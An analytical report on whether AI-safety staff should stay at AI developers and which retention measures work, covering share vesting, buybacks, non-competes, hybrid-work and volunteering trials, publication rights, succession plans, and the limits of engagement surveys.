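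80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job doesn't matter because someone else would do it. A company's offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the job better than the next candidate, and high pay and rapid hiring suggest that good people are scarce. The case that a person is hard to replace is stronger for a current employee, because even a brilliant newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems, as new nurses had to learn how their wards worked.

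Hiring a replacement can also leave another organization short of staff. If Anthropic fills a safety post by hiring a tester from METR, METR has to find a new tester.

An employee also shouldn't assume that others could replace her in the harmful part of her job but not in the good part, unless she has evidence that the good part requires rarer skills.

The formula leaves out any safety work the researcher could do elsewhere. If she could do 8 points of it at an outside evaluator, she should leave even if the company never replaced her. Carlsmith expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work somewhere else.

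In most cases between the two extremes, safety staff should stay and capability staff should leave. This is close to the advice from 80,000 Hours, which favours some safety roles and warns against most others unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post that the organisation had become more worried about these jobs by May 2024, when it decided to revise its guide.

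### Which premises have evidence

Insiders have better access to new models, although METR and other evaluators have gained some access. However, employment contracts limit what staff can say.

The evidence on whether employees can influence a company from inside is mixed. OpenAI's staff restored a chief executive, but its executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. More recently, Anthropic drafted a federal bill and circulated it privately. According to Wiblin, the bill would let the federal government halt a dangerous training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one particular court, and each order would expire after 45 days. He urged Anthropic's staff to object. After public criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though apparently not to let states halt training themselves. It isn't clear whether objections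 from staff contributed to that concession.

Very little evidence supports the replacement assumption. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, which suggests that it can fill posts quickly, but not that the new people are as good or as careful. A researcher could learn more by recording how long safety posts stay empty after people leave and which tests the company stops running.

Whether a developer makes the world safer overall is mostly a matter of judgement. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Even the harm from adding capability is open to dispute. 80,000 Hours notes that if progress slows now while computing power keeps growing, later progress could be faster and more dangerous.

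The two most detailed arguments for working inside AI developers, from 80,000 Hours and Carlsmith, are also less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Carlsmith worked for the same funder before he joined Anthropic.

### Staying, criticising and deciding when to leave

Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry in public while keeping their jobs and their access to Anthropic's models. They had some of the freedom that people usually gain by leaving. Fortune (2026) lists Hubinger's support among the things that set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones.

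Hirschman saw exit and voice reinforce each other in the collapse of East Germany in 1989. People leaving the country discredited the government and emboldened those who remained to protest. Some crowds chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying put". Coxon hoped for something similar from his former colleagues. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged researchers to "call for different conditions", such as an agreement between developers to slow down or a temporary ban on some capability work.

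Criticising from inside works only while the employer tolerates it, and some OpenAI staff may doubt that theirs will after the company's dismissals in October 2026. It also suits safety researchers better than capability staff, because a pretraining engineer who warns the public about her work but carries on with it is still speeding up the race to build more capable AI.

An employee can also stay but decide in advance what would make her leave. If Anthropic kept Carlsmith from the public writing he wants to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks Anthropic itself may one day have to drop out of the AI race, but another reader, Michael Dickens, had to ask him what conditions would justify that.

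A useful condition for resigning is one that other people could check. "I will resign if the company stops caring about safety" is too vague, because a company can change in steps that each seem reasonable, as Zarkesh says Anthropic did. "I will resign if we release a model without a test that our safety framework requires" is much harder to explain away. The employee could give a written copy to a friend outside the company, though confidentiality may stop her from telling the friend that the company had skipped the test.

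She also has to be able to afford to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to keep savings and friends outside those companies, and Carlsmith plans to live so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. If she tells her managers in advance what would make her leave, the condition also becomes a threat, and they will take it more seriously if several colleagues have made the same promise.

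## Which retention measures work?

Shares that vest over several years mostly postpone resignations. In randomised trials at a travel company and a bank, hybrid working and a day of volunteering prevented some resignations. No published study appears to have tested any retention measure on safety staff at AI developers. Keeping a safety researcher may do little for safety if her company no longer gives her computing power or acts on her results.

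### Do share grants prevent exits or postpone them?

Many companies pay staff partly in options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, used records from many workplaces to study employers that gave options to much of their workforce. For three years, while staff waited for a large grant to vest, annual turnover was about two percentage points lower. Turnover then jumped in the fourth year, reversing 87% of the fall.

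If a company of 1,000 people normally loses 200 a year, it would lose 180 a year for the first three years after a large grant and about 252 in the fourth. Over the four years, it would lose about 792 people instead of 800.

The options probably caused the delay, because turnover fell only when the stock market had risen since the grant. When the market had done badly, the options were worth little, so people had little reason to wait.

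*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern in individual employees' records. Shortly after their options vested, people quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than normal. If 1% usually quit in a month, 1.9% to 3.4% would quit in a month at the higher rate. The options delayed the average exit by three to five months. Only voluntary exits followed this pattern, as one would expect if people were waiting for their options to vest before leaving.

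Delaying a departure by a few months can still be valuable. For example, a developer halfway through testing a dangerous model may badly need its testers to stay until the tests are finished.

Employers can also avoid a sudden jump in exits by granting new shares before the old ones vest. Suppose an engineer receives $400,000 of shares every January, and a quarter of each grant vests at the end of each year. After a few years, she would forfeit $1 million of unvested shares by leaving just after a new grant, or $600,000 by leaving just before one. She always has unvested shares to lose, though they are worth less if the share price falls.

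### Bidding for researchers

OpenAI pays its staff unusually large amounts in shares. In *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, Jacobs relays a Wall Street Journal report that share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across roughly 4,000 employees. That was on course to equal 46% of the company's revenue, compared with about 6% typically spent by technology companies in the year before they listed.

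OpenAI still seems to have lost a larger share of its staff that year than Anthropic did. This doesn't prove that high pay fails to keep people, because a company that is losing staff has more reason to raise pay.

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees accepted jobs there. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses for some research and engineering staff, a few of them worth millions. It is hard to tell whether the bonuses worked, because OpenAI presumably gave them to the people it was most afraid of losing, and comparing recipients with colleagues who got nothing would therefore be misleading.

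Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He told the Big Technology podcast in July 2025 that Anthropic assigns each recruit a level and doesn't negotiate over it. He thought it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had happened to pick their name.

Research on a large American retailer gives his argument some support. In *Fairness and Frictions* (2019), Arindrajit Dube, Laura Giuliano and Jonathan Leonard studied pay rises that differed for arbitrary reasons between workers on very similar wages. Workers were more likely to quit when their peers got more than they did, but a rise had little effect on quitting when their peers got a similar one. Shop workers have very different options from AI researchers, but a counter-offer that keeps one researcher could plausibly unsettle several colleagues who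 hear about it.

Anthropic was also able to refuse because its share price was rising so fast. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives its valuation in March 2025 as $61.5 billion. By November 2026 it was about $1.5 trillion, or 24 times as much. Each share gained less than that because the company issued new ones, but a rival hiring someone with a 2025 share grant would still have had to replace a very large sum. Amodei's policy might have looked much less wise if the share price had not risen.

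OpenAI has also dropped its rule that new employees must work for six months before any shares vest. Coxon lost his entire stake in Anthropic by leaving after four months. If his shares had vested evenly each month for four years with no initial wait, he would have kept a twelfth of them. Ending the wait makes a job offer more attractive, but it also means that disappointed recruits, including those who object to the company's approach to safety, forfeit less by leaving early.

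### What happens when staff can sell

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026. In August, OpenAI bought another $7 billion of shares from its employees, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026).

These sales could affect retention in either direction. An engineer who wants to buy a house no longer needs to move to a company whose shares she can sell, but once she has received $5 million she can afford to take a year off, work for a charity or resign on principle.

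The terms of a share sale can give employees a small reason to stay. When Anthropic bought back shares in 2025, people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a limit of $2 million each. Someone who had worked there for 22 months would have had a good reason to stay two more months if she expected another sale on the same terms. Former employees could also sell, so anyone past the two-year mark could leave and still take part.

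Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) estimates that employees held shares worth an average of nearly $44 million each at that price, although early hires have far more than recent ones and some of the shares have yet to vest.

Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

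Limits on selling give people much less reason to stay than vesting does. Suppose an engineer holds 100,000 shares, of which 60,000 have vested. If she resigns, she loses the other 40,000, worth $3.3 million at the listing price. She keeps the 60,000 and has to wait to sell them whether or not she resigns. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a selling schedule that covers both current and former employees.

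A listing can even remove an obstacle to leaving. At many start-ups, people who leave lose their options unless they use them within a few months. They must pay for the shares, and often pay tax on the gain, before they can sell any. Anthropic's staff pay only $2.91 a share on average to use their options, but the tax on a gain of $80 a share could be very large. Once the shares trade publicly, staff can sell some to pay the bill.

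IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quotes Andrew Benson telling CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. If that is the main reason so few have left, some departures have probably only been postponed. Someone who joined in March 2025 with shares vesting over four years has a strong reason to stay until March 2029. Anthropic's retention will be easier to judge once its most valuable grants have vested.

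### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars people from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. For decades, Michigan refused to enforce these clauses. In 1985, its legislature accidentally repealed the ban while rewriting competition law, according to FindLaw's *Non-Compete Agreements Take a Toll on Specialized Technical Workers, MIT Researcher Finds*.

Michigan's legislators made non-compete clauses enforceable by mistake, not in response to how often people changed jobs, so the change created a useful natural experiment. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compares the change in inventors' job moves in Michigan with the change elsewhere, allowing for upheavals in the state's car industry. It reports that inventors changed employers less once companies could enforce the clauses.

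But Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that non-competes also drove knowledge workers from Michigan to states that did not enforce such clauses. The effect was strongest among workers who collaborated more and whose work was more influential, so a clause meant to keep an employer's best people may lead some of them to leave the state.

California bans non-competes, so AI developers can't use them to keep the many researchers who work there. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that Google, Apple and other employers instead illegally agreed not to hire one another's workers, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2015.

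Google DeepMind can use non-competes in Britain, and the Michigan results suggest that its reported paid waits of up to a year prevent some moves. The waits may also deter researchers choosing between London and San Francisco, because a job in California leaves them free to change employers.

A non-compete does little for DeepMind's own safety work, because it takes effect only after the researcher has left. An alignment researcher who spends a year waiting to join Anthropic may do no safety research for either company in that time. The clause makes more sense for people who improve a model's capabilities, because their knowledge would help a competitor move faster. It would not restrain someone like Coxon, who planned to leave the industry.

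### Hybrid working and the first day

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance at Trip.com, a Chinese travel-technology company. For six months, those born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came into the office every day.

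In those six months, 7.2% of the office group quit (about 59 of 820 people), compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group (about 38 of 792), a rate one-third lower. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly five percentage points. Performance reviews and promotions over the next two years showed no sign of harm from hybrid working, and the company's 653 software engineers wrote as much code as before.

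Resentment in the office group can't easily explain the difference, because people in the same divisions had quit at a higher rate, 9.8%, in the six months before the trial. The researchers suspect that some of the office group stayed because they correctly guessed that the company would soon offer hybrid work to everyone.

Hybrid working made no measurable difference to quit rates among managers, who rarely quit anyway. The quit rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2% among women and from 6.2% to 5.2% among men, though the fall among men could easily be chance. The trial doesn't establish that men benefit less, because the difference between the two effects is about four percentage points, with a margin of error of about five.

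AI developers may have little left to gain from letting staff work partly from home. Anthropic has asked staff in its job advertisements to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, whereas Trip.com required three days in five. Nobody in the public AI cases has given commuting as a reason for leaving, but people who leave for that reason are unlikely to announce it publicly.

A much smaller change seemed to help at Wipro, which runs call centres in India. *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) compares three inductions for new staff. In the first, 96 people spent an hour of their first day thinking about when they were at their best and how to work that way in the new job. They then introduced themselves to their colleagues on that basis and received sweatshirts with their own names on them. Another 101 heard about the company's achievements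 and got sweatshirts with Wipro's name, and 408 had the usual induction.

Over about seven months, turnover was 47% higher in the usual group, and 27% higher in the group that had heard about Wipro's achievements, than in the group that had talked about themselves.

These results need more caution than those from Trip.com. Wipro's recruits started in batches of 15 to 25, and the researchers assigned whole batches to each kind of induction. The 96 people probably came from only about five batches, so one good trainer or one difficult customer account could have shifted the results.

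Harvard found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her collaborators account for their data on Many Co-Authors' page *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best?*. Daniel Cable writes there that Gino did not collect the Wipro data and that he and Bradley Staats have reproduced the results from it. They don't have the data from the paper's laboratory experiment, so that part deserves much less trust.

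Even if the effect is real, an hour's induction may do less to retain AI researchers. Turnover at Indian call centres was often 50% to 70% a year, and many of Wipro's staff burned out within months. A safety researcher with ten years' experience in alignment probably needs little help to see how a job fits her strengths, though she may need much more if the company later moves her to a job that doesn't fit them.

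### Purpose and the right to publish

Some people stay longer when their employer lets them do work they find worthwhile. *Corporate Social Initiatives Facilitate Employee Retention* (Bode, Singh and Rogan, 2016) describes a global consulting firm that lent consultants to charities and development organisations. The placements had a long waiting list even though consultants took a pay cut during them. In more than six years of records covering 10,634 employees, those who took part were up to 32% less likely to leave than similar colleagues.

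The consultants chose to apply, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways that weren't recorded. But a survey at the firm found that people keen to join the scheme were more likely than others to be thinking of leaving, so it is less likely that the scheme simply attracted loyal staff. The academic version, Bode, Singh and Rogan (2015), concludes that the projects caused at least part of the difference.

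The benefit was weaker when projects lasted six months or longer, and it disappeared for people sent to distant emerging markets. Some of them said they had lost touch with colleagues and found it hard to come back.

A later trial, reported in *The Effects of a Short-Term Corporate Social Impact Activity on Employee Turnover* (Portocarrero and Burbano, 2024), avoided self-selection by volunteers. A Peruvian bank invited randomly selected new employees to a third day of induction without telling them what it involved. The employees spent the day at a school for low-income students, coaching them on their plans after graduation. Columbia Business School reports that these employees were 50% less likely than other recruits to have left a year later.

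That is a surprisingly large effect for a single day. IE University's *The Well-Being Effect* reports that the trial had only 221 people, so the real effect may be much smaller. The comparison group apparently had no extra day out of any kind, so some of the benefit may have come from spending an enjoyable day with colleagues.

Safety staff already do work they consider important, so a day at a school is unlikely to change their minds about an AI developer. A more promising idea for other employees, suggested by the consulting scheme, is to lend pretraining engineers to a safety team for a few months. Coxon reportedly switched to safety research only a week before he resigned, so his case doesn't show whether the work could have kept him. Lending engineers to a safety team could also make some want to leave, if they learned enough about the risks.

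Scientists will also accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each biologist received from companies that let researchers pursue and publish their own work with those from companies that didn't. Because the offers went to the same person, differences in ability could not explain the gap in pay. MIT News puts the discount at 20% to 25%. At that rate, a biologist offered $100,000 by a company that didn't let her publish would have accepted $75,000 to $80,000 from one that did.

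Stern studied what people accept when they take a job, not whether they stay, but his result still suggests that restricting publishing makes an employer's jobs less attractive. The company in the example would have to raise the biologist's pay by 25% to 33% to compensate.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind had good commercial reasons, since rivals had built their chatbots on ideas that Google published. But a researcher who joined when publishing was easy may feel that the company has changed the terms of her job, as Cunningham reportedly felt at OpenAI.

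At current pay levels, more money may not make up for limits on publishing. A biologist on $80,000 would notice an extra $20,000, but an AI researcher with $20 million in shares might not notice an extra $100,000. She may care much more about whether anyone outside the company knows what she has discovered.

### Keeping the person and keeping the work

Most of the studies above measured whether people stayed, left or changed employers. None measured whether a team kept its purpose, resources or influence. The cases at AI developers show that a person's work can end even if they stay at the company, or continue after they leave.

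| | The work kept a team | The work lost its team |
|---|---|---|
| **The person stayed** | Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Achiam, who became OpenAI's chief futurist when it closed Mission Alignment |
| **The person left** | Heidecke, whose role as head of safety systems passed to Jain | Leike, whose Superalignment team OpenAI dissolved |

Pay can recruit or keep a person without preserving their team. A retention bonus for Achiam would have looked like a success in February 2026, because he stayed, but it would have done nothing for his team. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. Scandinaro took the job, but OpenAI reportedly split up the Preparedness team within six months.

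Large holdings of unvested shares may keep critics in their jobs but also keep them quiet, because they would lose the shares if they were dismissed, just as they would if they resigned. The company then counts a silent critic as a retained employee, although it no longer hears what she thinks.

The stock-market listing gives employees another reason not to speak up, even if they would keep their jobs. Their shares now have a daily market price, which a public warning could lower. If an Anthropic employee with $44 million in shares publishes a warning and the share price falls by 1%, she loses $440,000 on paper, and her colleagues lose money too.

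Shares can also influence employees who don't want the money for themselves. Anthropic staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three times as much. If the match also covers shares that vest in future, every $1 million that vests could bring charities $2 million. An altruistic employee may feel she has no right to give that up by resigning over a disagreement about testing.

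Paying in equity can also affect which employees stay. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that options tend to attract optimistic employees. Someone who expects Anthropic to keep growing will value its shares more than someone who thinks governments should halt its training runs. If both receive the same grant, the optimist has more reason to stay, so a company that pays mostly in shares might lose more of its pessimists over several years.

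Hubinger and Marks show that some people speak out even though they hold shares. People who have sold a lot of their shares may also find it easier to object, since they could live comfortably without the job. This makes it hard to predict whether Anthropic's listing will lead to more or less criticism from its staff.

### Terms that answer the complaints

Safety staff have mostly complained about things that higher pay can't fix. Four other measures would protect their work more directly, and three of them address complaints that people made when they left.

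**Protected computing power** would address Leike's complaint that his team was short of chips. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows how the wording of such a promise can go wrong. Under a stronger promise, the company would reserve a share of whatever computing power it has at any given time, forbid product teams from borrowing it, and publish how much the safety team used each quarter. The team would still have to use it well, so more chips would not make up for losing the only person who knew how to run the experiments.

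**Authority over releases** would address the concern of people who, like Robinson, thought the company launched products first and fixed them later. The head of testing could be given the power to delay a launch unless the board overruled her in writing. Investigators recommended a similar independent authority for NASA after the Columbia accident. This power might not make her stay longer, because she would carry more of the blame if a model she approved did harm, and she might resign the first time the board overruled her. But if she resigned over that, outsiders would learn of a specific decision they could ask about.

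**Publication rights** would help with Brundage's and Cunningham's complaints. An unlimited right would be reckless because some results could help a person build a weapon or let a rival copy a model. A company could give itself 30 days to object to a safety paper and have someone outside the product teams settle disputes. Carlsmith negotiated freer terms for his personal writing when he joined Anthropic, so developers can be flexible for people they want to hire. Similar terms for conversations with outside assessors might have prevented the dispute over what OpenAI's dismissed researchers told METR.

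**Succession plans** don't address any of the complaints, but they may do the most to preserve the work when someone leaves. For each important test, a company could train a second person and have her run it alone while the usual tester is away for two weeks. If she gets stuck, the company can fix the gap while the usual tester still works there. But a tester who is easy to replace has less leverage when she threatens to resign over a skipped test, so staff may want authority over releases before they agree to write down everything they know.

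None of these measures would satisfy someone who, like Coxon, objects to the race itself.

No published study seems to have tested how any of the four measures affects retention or quality of work among AI safety staff. A conventional trial would be difficult because the teams are small. If 15% of safety staff normally leave in a year and a new measure halved that rate, researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Most developers probably don't employ that many safety staff.

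A study that measured safety teams' work would need fewer people than one that measured departures. A developer could reserve computing power for some safety teams six months before the others, and record how many planned experiments each team finished and how long its vacancies took to fill. To assess its succession plans, it could count this month, without waiting for anyone else to resign, how many of its dangerous-capability tests at least two people can run and interpret.

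## What do engagement surveys measure, and what do they predict?

Engagement surveys measure how people feel about their work, or how well they think their workplace supports them. Teams with higher scores tend to perform somewhat better and lose fewer people. But a company's average can rise because its unhappiest staff have left. The standard questions also don't cover whether the employer is acting safely.

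Surveys can still show a developer what worries employees before they resign, while turnover figures count only people the company has already lost. Surveys can also show how common a worry is, which Mills's anonymous sources could not.

### Where the idea came from

Organisational psychologist William Kahn introduced the idea of employee engagement in 1990 after studying counsellors at a summer camp and staff at an architecture firm. He wanted to know why people fully involve themselves in their work at some moments and hold back at others. According to *Everyday Experiences of Engagement*, he saw engagement as a state that fluctuates. A tester might be fully engaged in the morning while looking for a flaw in a new model, and barely engaged in a budget meeting that afternoon.

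Kahn thought people needed three things to engage: work that felt meaningful, enough energy to do it, and psychological safety, by which he meant being able to show what they thought without harming their standing or career. In a 2004 study at an American insurance company, all three were associated with higher engagement, meaningfulness most strongly, according to Psych Safety's *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*.

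### The Utrecht scale and the Q12

Academic researchers mostly use the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale (UWES). Its designers treated engagement as the opposite of burnout. Schaufeli and Bakker (2004) explain in the questionnaire's manual, *Utrecht Work Engagement Scale*, that many of the first 24 items were burnout questions reworded as positive statements. The designers dropped seven items that worked badly, and a later version has nine.

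Many employers instead use the Q12, a set of 12 questions sold by Gallup, an American polling and consulting company. The sample questions below are paraphrases.

| | Nine-item UWES | Q12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Feelings at work: vigour, dedication and absorption | Conditions at work |
| **Sample questions** | How often are you full of energy at work? Does your job inspire you? Do you get carried away by what you're doing? | Do you know what your job requires? Do you have the equipment to do it well? Do your opinions count? |
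| **Answers** | 0 (never) to 6 (always) | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| **Score** | Average of the nine answers, or of the three for each part | Average of the 12 answers |

On the UWES, someone who averages 4 for vigour, 6 for dedication and 5 for absorption scores 5 overall. The overall score doesn't show that she is devoted to her work but has less energy for it.

The same person can score very differently on the two questionnaires. An alignment researcher who loves her subject but can't get enough chips might score near the top of the UWES. On the Q12, she would probably give her employer low marks for equipment, and perhaps for ignoring her opinion. A complaint like Leike's is therefore more likely to show up on the Q12.

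### Checking that the questions agree

Researchers usually check a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its questions. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another, and vary by similar amounts, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 4.5/5, or 0.9. Values for the UWES are typically between 0.8 and 0.9, which is good. But alpha can't show that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Nine rewordings of "Do you like your job?" would have a very high alpha but wouldn't measure absorption.

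The three parts of the UWES are also hard to tell apart. In Finnish data, the correlations between them ranged from 0.83 to 0.97. *Psychometric properties of the Russian version of the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale* concludes that scoring the nine items as one scale or as three makes almost no practical difference.

Engagement as the UWES measures it also changes less than Kahn's description suggests. In a seven-year study of Finnish employees, stable differences between people accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in scores. A person's engagement may vary over short periods around a level that rarely changes much. A team's low score may therefore reflect who is on the team as well as how the company treats them.

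### Is engagement just satisfaction under another name?

Engagement surveys overlap heavily with older measures of how people feel about their jobs. Supporters of engagement as a separate concept reply that it involves energy, which a satisfied person may lack. An engineer with an easy job and a good salary, for example, could be satisfied but hardly engaged.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Michael Christian, Adela Garza and Jerel Slaughter supports treating engagement as partly distinct from job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation. Engagement correlated at 0.53 with satisfaction and 0.59 with commitment. Squaring those correlations shows that engagement shares 28% of its variation with satisfaction and 35% with commitment, less than half in each case.

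In 2010, Daniel Newman and colleagues combined job satisfaction, commitment and involvement into one general factor, which correlated with engagement at 0.77, meaning the two shared 59% of their variation. This is compatible with the lower correlations for individual attitudes, because several attitudes together can capture more of engagement than any one of them. A company that already measures all three well probably has much of the information that an engagement survey would provide.

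The Q12 is even harder to separate from satisfaction. In a 2002 paper, James Harter and Theodore Hayes of Gallup, with the academic Frank Schmidt, included satisfaction in their definition of engagement. They also found that one question about overall satisfaction predicted a combined measure of business results about as well as the Q12 did.

### Engagement and performance

The best evidence links engagement to how well people do their main tasks. The Enterprise Research Centre (2019) reports that Christian and colleagues drew on more than 200 published and 30 unpublished articles and found an average correlation of 0.43 between engagement and task performance. If engagement and performance both follow bell curves, about 64% of the more engaged half of a workforce would perform better than the median, compared with 36% of the less engaged half. A more recent meta-analysis, *The Link between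 Work Engagement and Job Performance*, identified 174 studies and found correlations of about 0.36, which would change those shares to 62% and 38%.

Christian and colleagues corrected their figure for measurement error, so it is higher than the correlation an employer would see. If a survey has a reliability of 0.8 and managers' performance ratings have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30/√(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.43. The correction is reasonable for studying how engagement and performance are related. But an employer has only the imperfect scores, so its predictions will be less accurate than the corrected figure suggests.

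They also found that engagement explained an extra 19% of the variation in task performance beyond older job attitudes. That looks too high, because a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation on its own, and engagement would normally add less after allowing for attitudes that overlap with it. It can add this much if those attitudes were masking part of its link with performance, but it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere.

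*Meaning antecedents and outcomes of employee engagement*, a review of 214 studies, linked engagement to morale, helpfulness, and task and organisational performance, with the most robust evidence for task performance. It also found six different meanings of engagement in the research, so two studies of engagement may be about different things.

### Gallup's figures on turnover and accidents

Gallup has much more data than any university team. *The Relationship Between Engagement at Work and Organizational Outcomes* (Gallup, 2026) covers more than 100,000 teams in 347 organisations and relates their Q12 engagement scores to 11 outcomes.

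In its 2020 edition, Gallup compared the most engaged quarter of teams with the least engaged quarter. The most engaged teams had 64% fewer accidents. Their turnover was 18% lower in high-turnover organisations and 43% lower in low-turnover ones.

These differences sound larger than the correlations behind them because they are between the most and least engaged teams, with the middle half left out. In the 2002 paper, which covered 7,939 business units in 36 companies, Harter and colleagues estimated the corrected correlation with engagement at −0.30 for turnover and −0.32 for accidents. With the accident correlation, about 60% of the less engaged half of business units would have more accidents than the median, compared with 40% of the more engaged half.

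The correlations also describe whole units. A company could use them to guess which of its offices will lose the most people, but they don't show which person in an office will leave.

Gallup has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells the questionnaire and advice on raising the scores. The findings may still be right, and the 2002 paper appeared in a leading academic journal, but outsiders have trouble checking them. *Analyses (Construct and Criterion-related Validation)* reports that researchers gave up on comparing the Q12 with other engagement scales because Gallup would not share answers to individual questions or from individual people.

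An independent test would need those survey answers and each team's later records of exits and accidents. It should also include a simple question about satisfaction, to check whether the other questions improve on a forecast from satisfaction alone. Accident records can mislead, because staff who trust their managers may report more of what goes wrong, as the nurses in Edmondson's better-led units apparently did.

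### Which comes first?

Many engagement studies are cross-sectional, meaning the researchers measured everything at about the same time. Suppose safety teams with higher engagement also finish more tests. Their members may work harder because they are engaged, or feel engaged because the tests are going well. A manager who gets a team enough computing power could also increase both engagement and the number of tests finished. A single survey would show the same correlation in all three cases.

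A correlation can also arise from how people fill in forms. Someone rating her own energy and performance may mark both too high on a cheerful day and too low on a bad one.

Repeated surveys can help show whether satisfaction predicts success or the reverse, but studies using them disagree. Benjamin Schneider and colleagues followed 35 companies over eight years and reported in 2003 that financial success mostly predicted later job satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted later success. A 2010 paper by Harter and colleagues used repeated Q12 surveys of 2,178 business units and found stronger evidence for the opposite direction. One possible reason for the difference is that a local manager can affect how an office performs this year, while a whole company's profits depend on many other things. The Q12 study was also largely the work of Gallup's own staff.

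At an AI developer, success may be a more likely cause of high engagement than good management. A company whose valuation has risen 24-fold in under two years will probably have cheerful staff regardless of how well it manages them.

### How a score can rise when nobody is happier

Departures can raise the average survey score by removing people who gave low scores. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 give a score of 4 out of 5 and the other 30 give a 2. The average is (70 × 4 + 30 × 2)/100, or 3.4. If 20 of the 30 unhappy people leave and everyone else answers as before, the average rises to (70 × 4 + 10 × 2)/80, or 3.75.

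This is survivor bias, and it can hide a real decline. If the remaining 80 people's scores each fell by 0.3 points, the average would be 3.45. Managers would see a small improvement even though a fifth of the staff had left and everyone else had become less happy.

Unhappy people not answering the survey can have the same effect. If nobody leaves but half of the 30 unhappy people don't reply, the average of those who do is 3.65.

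The best remedy is to compare the same people over time. The 80 who stayed also averaged 3.75 in the first survey, so a matched comparison would correctly show no change. But the company would have to link each person's answers from one year to the next, and staff would have to trust whoever did the linking. An outside firm could do this and give managers only the totals.

### Surveys inside an AI developer

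Rapid growth makes AI developers' average survey scores harder to interpret. People often feel best about a job soon after they start, and by the rough estimate given earlier, 63% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers have been there for less than a year. If those newcomers averaged 4.2 and everyone else averaged 3.4, the overall score would be 3.9. If hiring then slowed and newcomers fell to 30% of the staff, the score would drop to 3.6, even if neither group's average had changed. A company could avoid this by reporting the two groups separately.

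Large layoffs cause a similar problem because they change who answers the survey. In June 2023, the press reported leaked results from Meta's staff survey, in which about 26% of employees were confident in the company's leadership, down from 31% the previous autumn. Meta had cut more than 11,000 jobs between the two surveys, so many people who answered the first had left by the second. The fall probably reflects real anger among those who stayed, but the change in respondents could explain some of it. The survey covered the whole company, so it is weak evidence about Meta's AI researchers and no evidence about its safety staff in particular.

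Engagement surveys offer little anonymity in a small team. Suppose a safety team of eight averages 3.5, and the company also publishes an average of 3.86 for the seven who are engineers. The team's scores add up to 28 and the engineers' to 27, so the eighth member, a policy specialist, must have given a 1. Many employers withhold results for groups of fewer than five, but that rule would not withhold either of these averages. A written comment about a particular test could identify its author even faster.

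An employee who sees this risk may give a safe answer or not answer at all. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, a high score for trust in management would be hard to interpret, because some people might have given high ratings out of trust and others out of fear. In a team of eight, one person who answers 4 instead of 2 raises the average by a quarter of a point.

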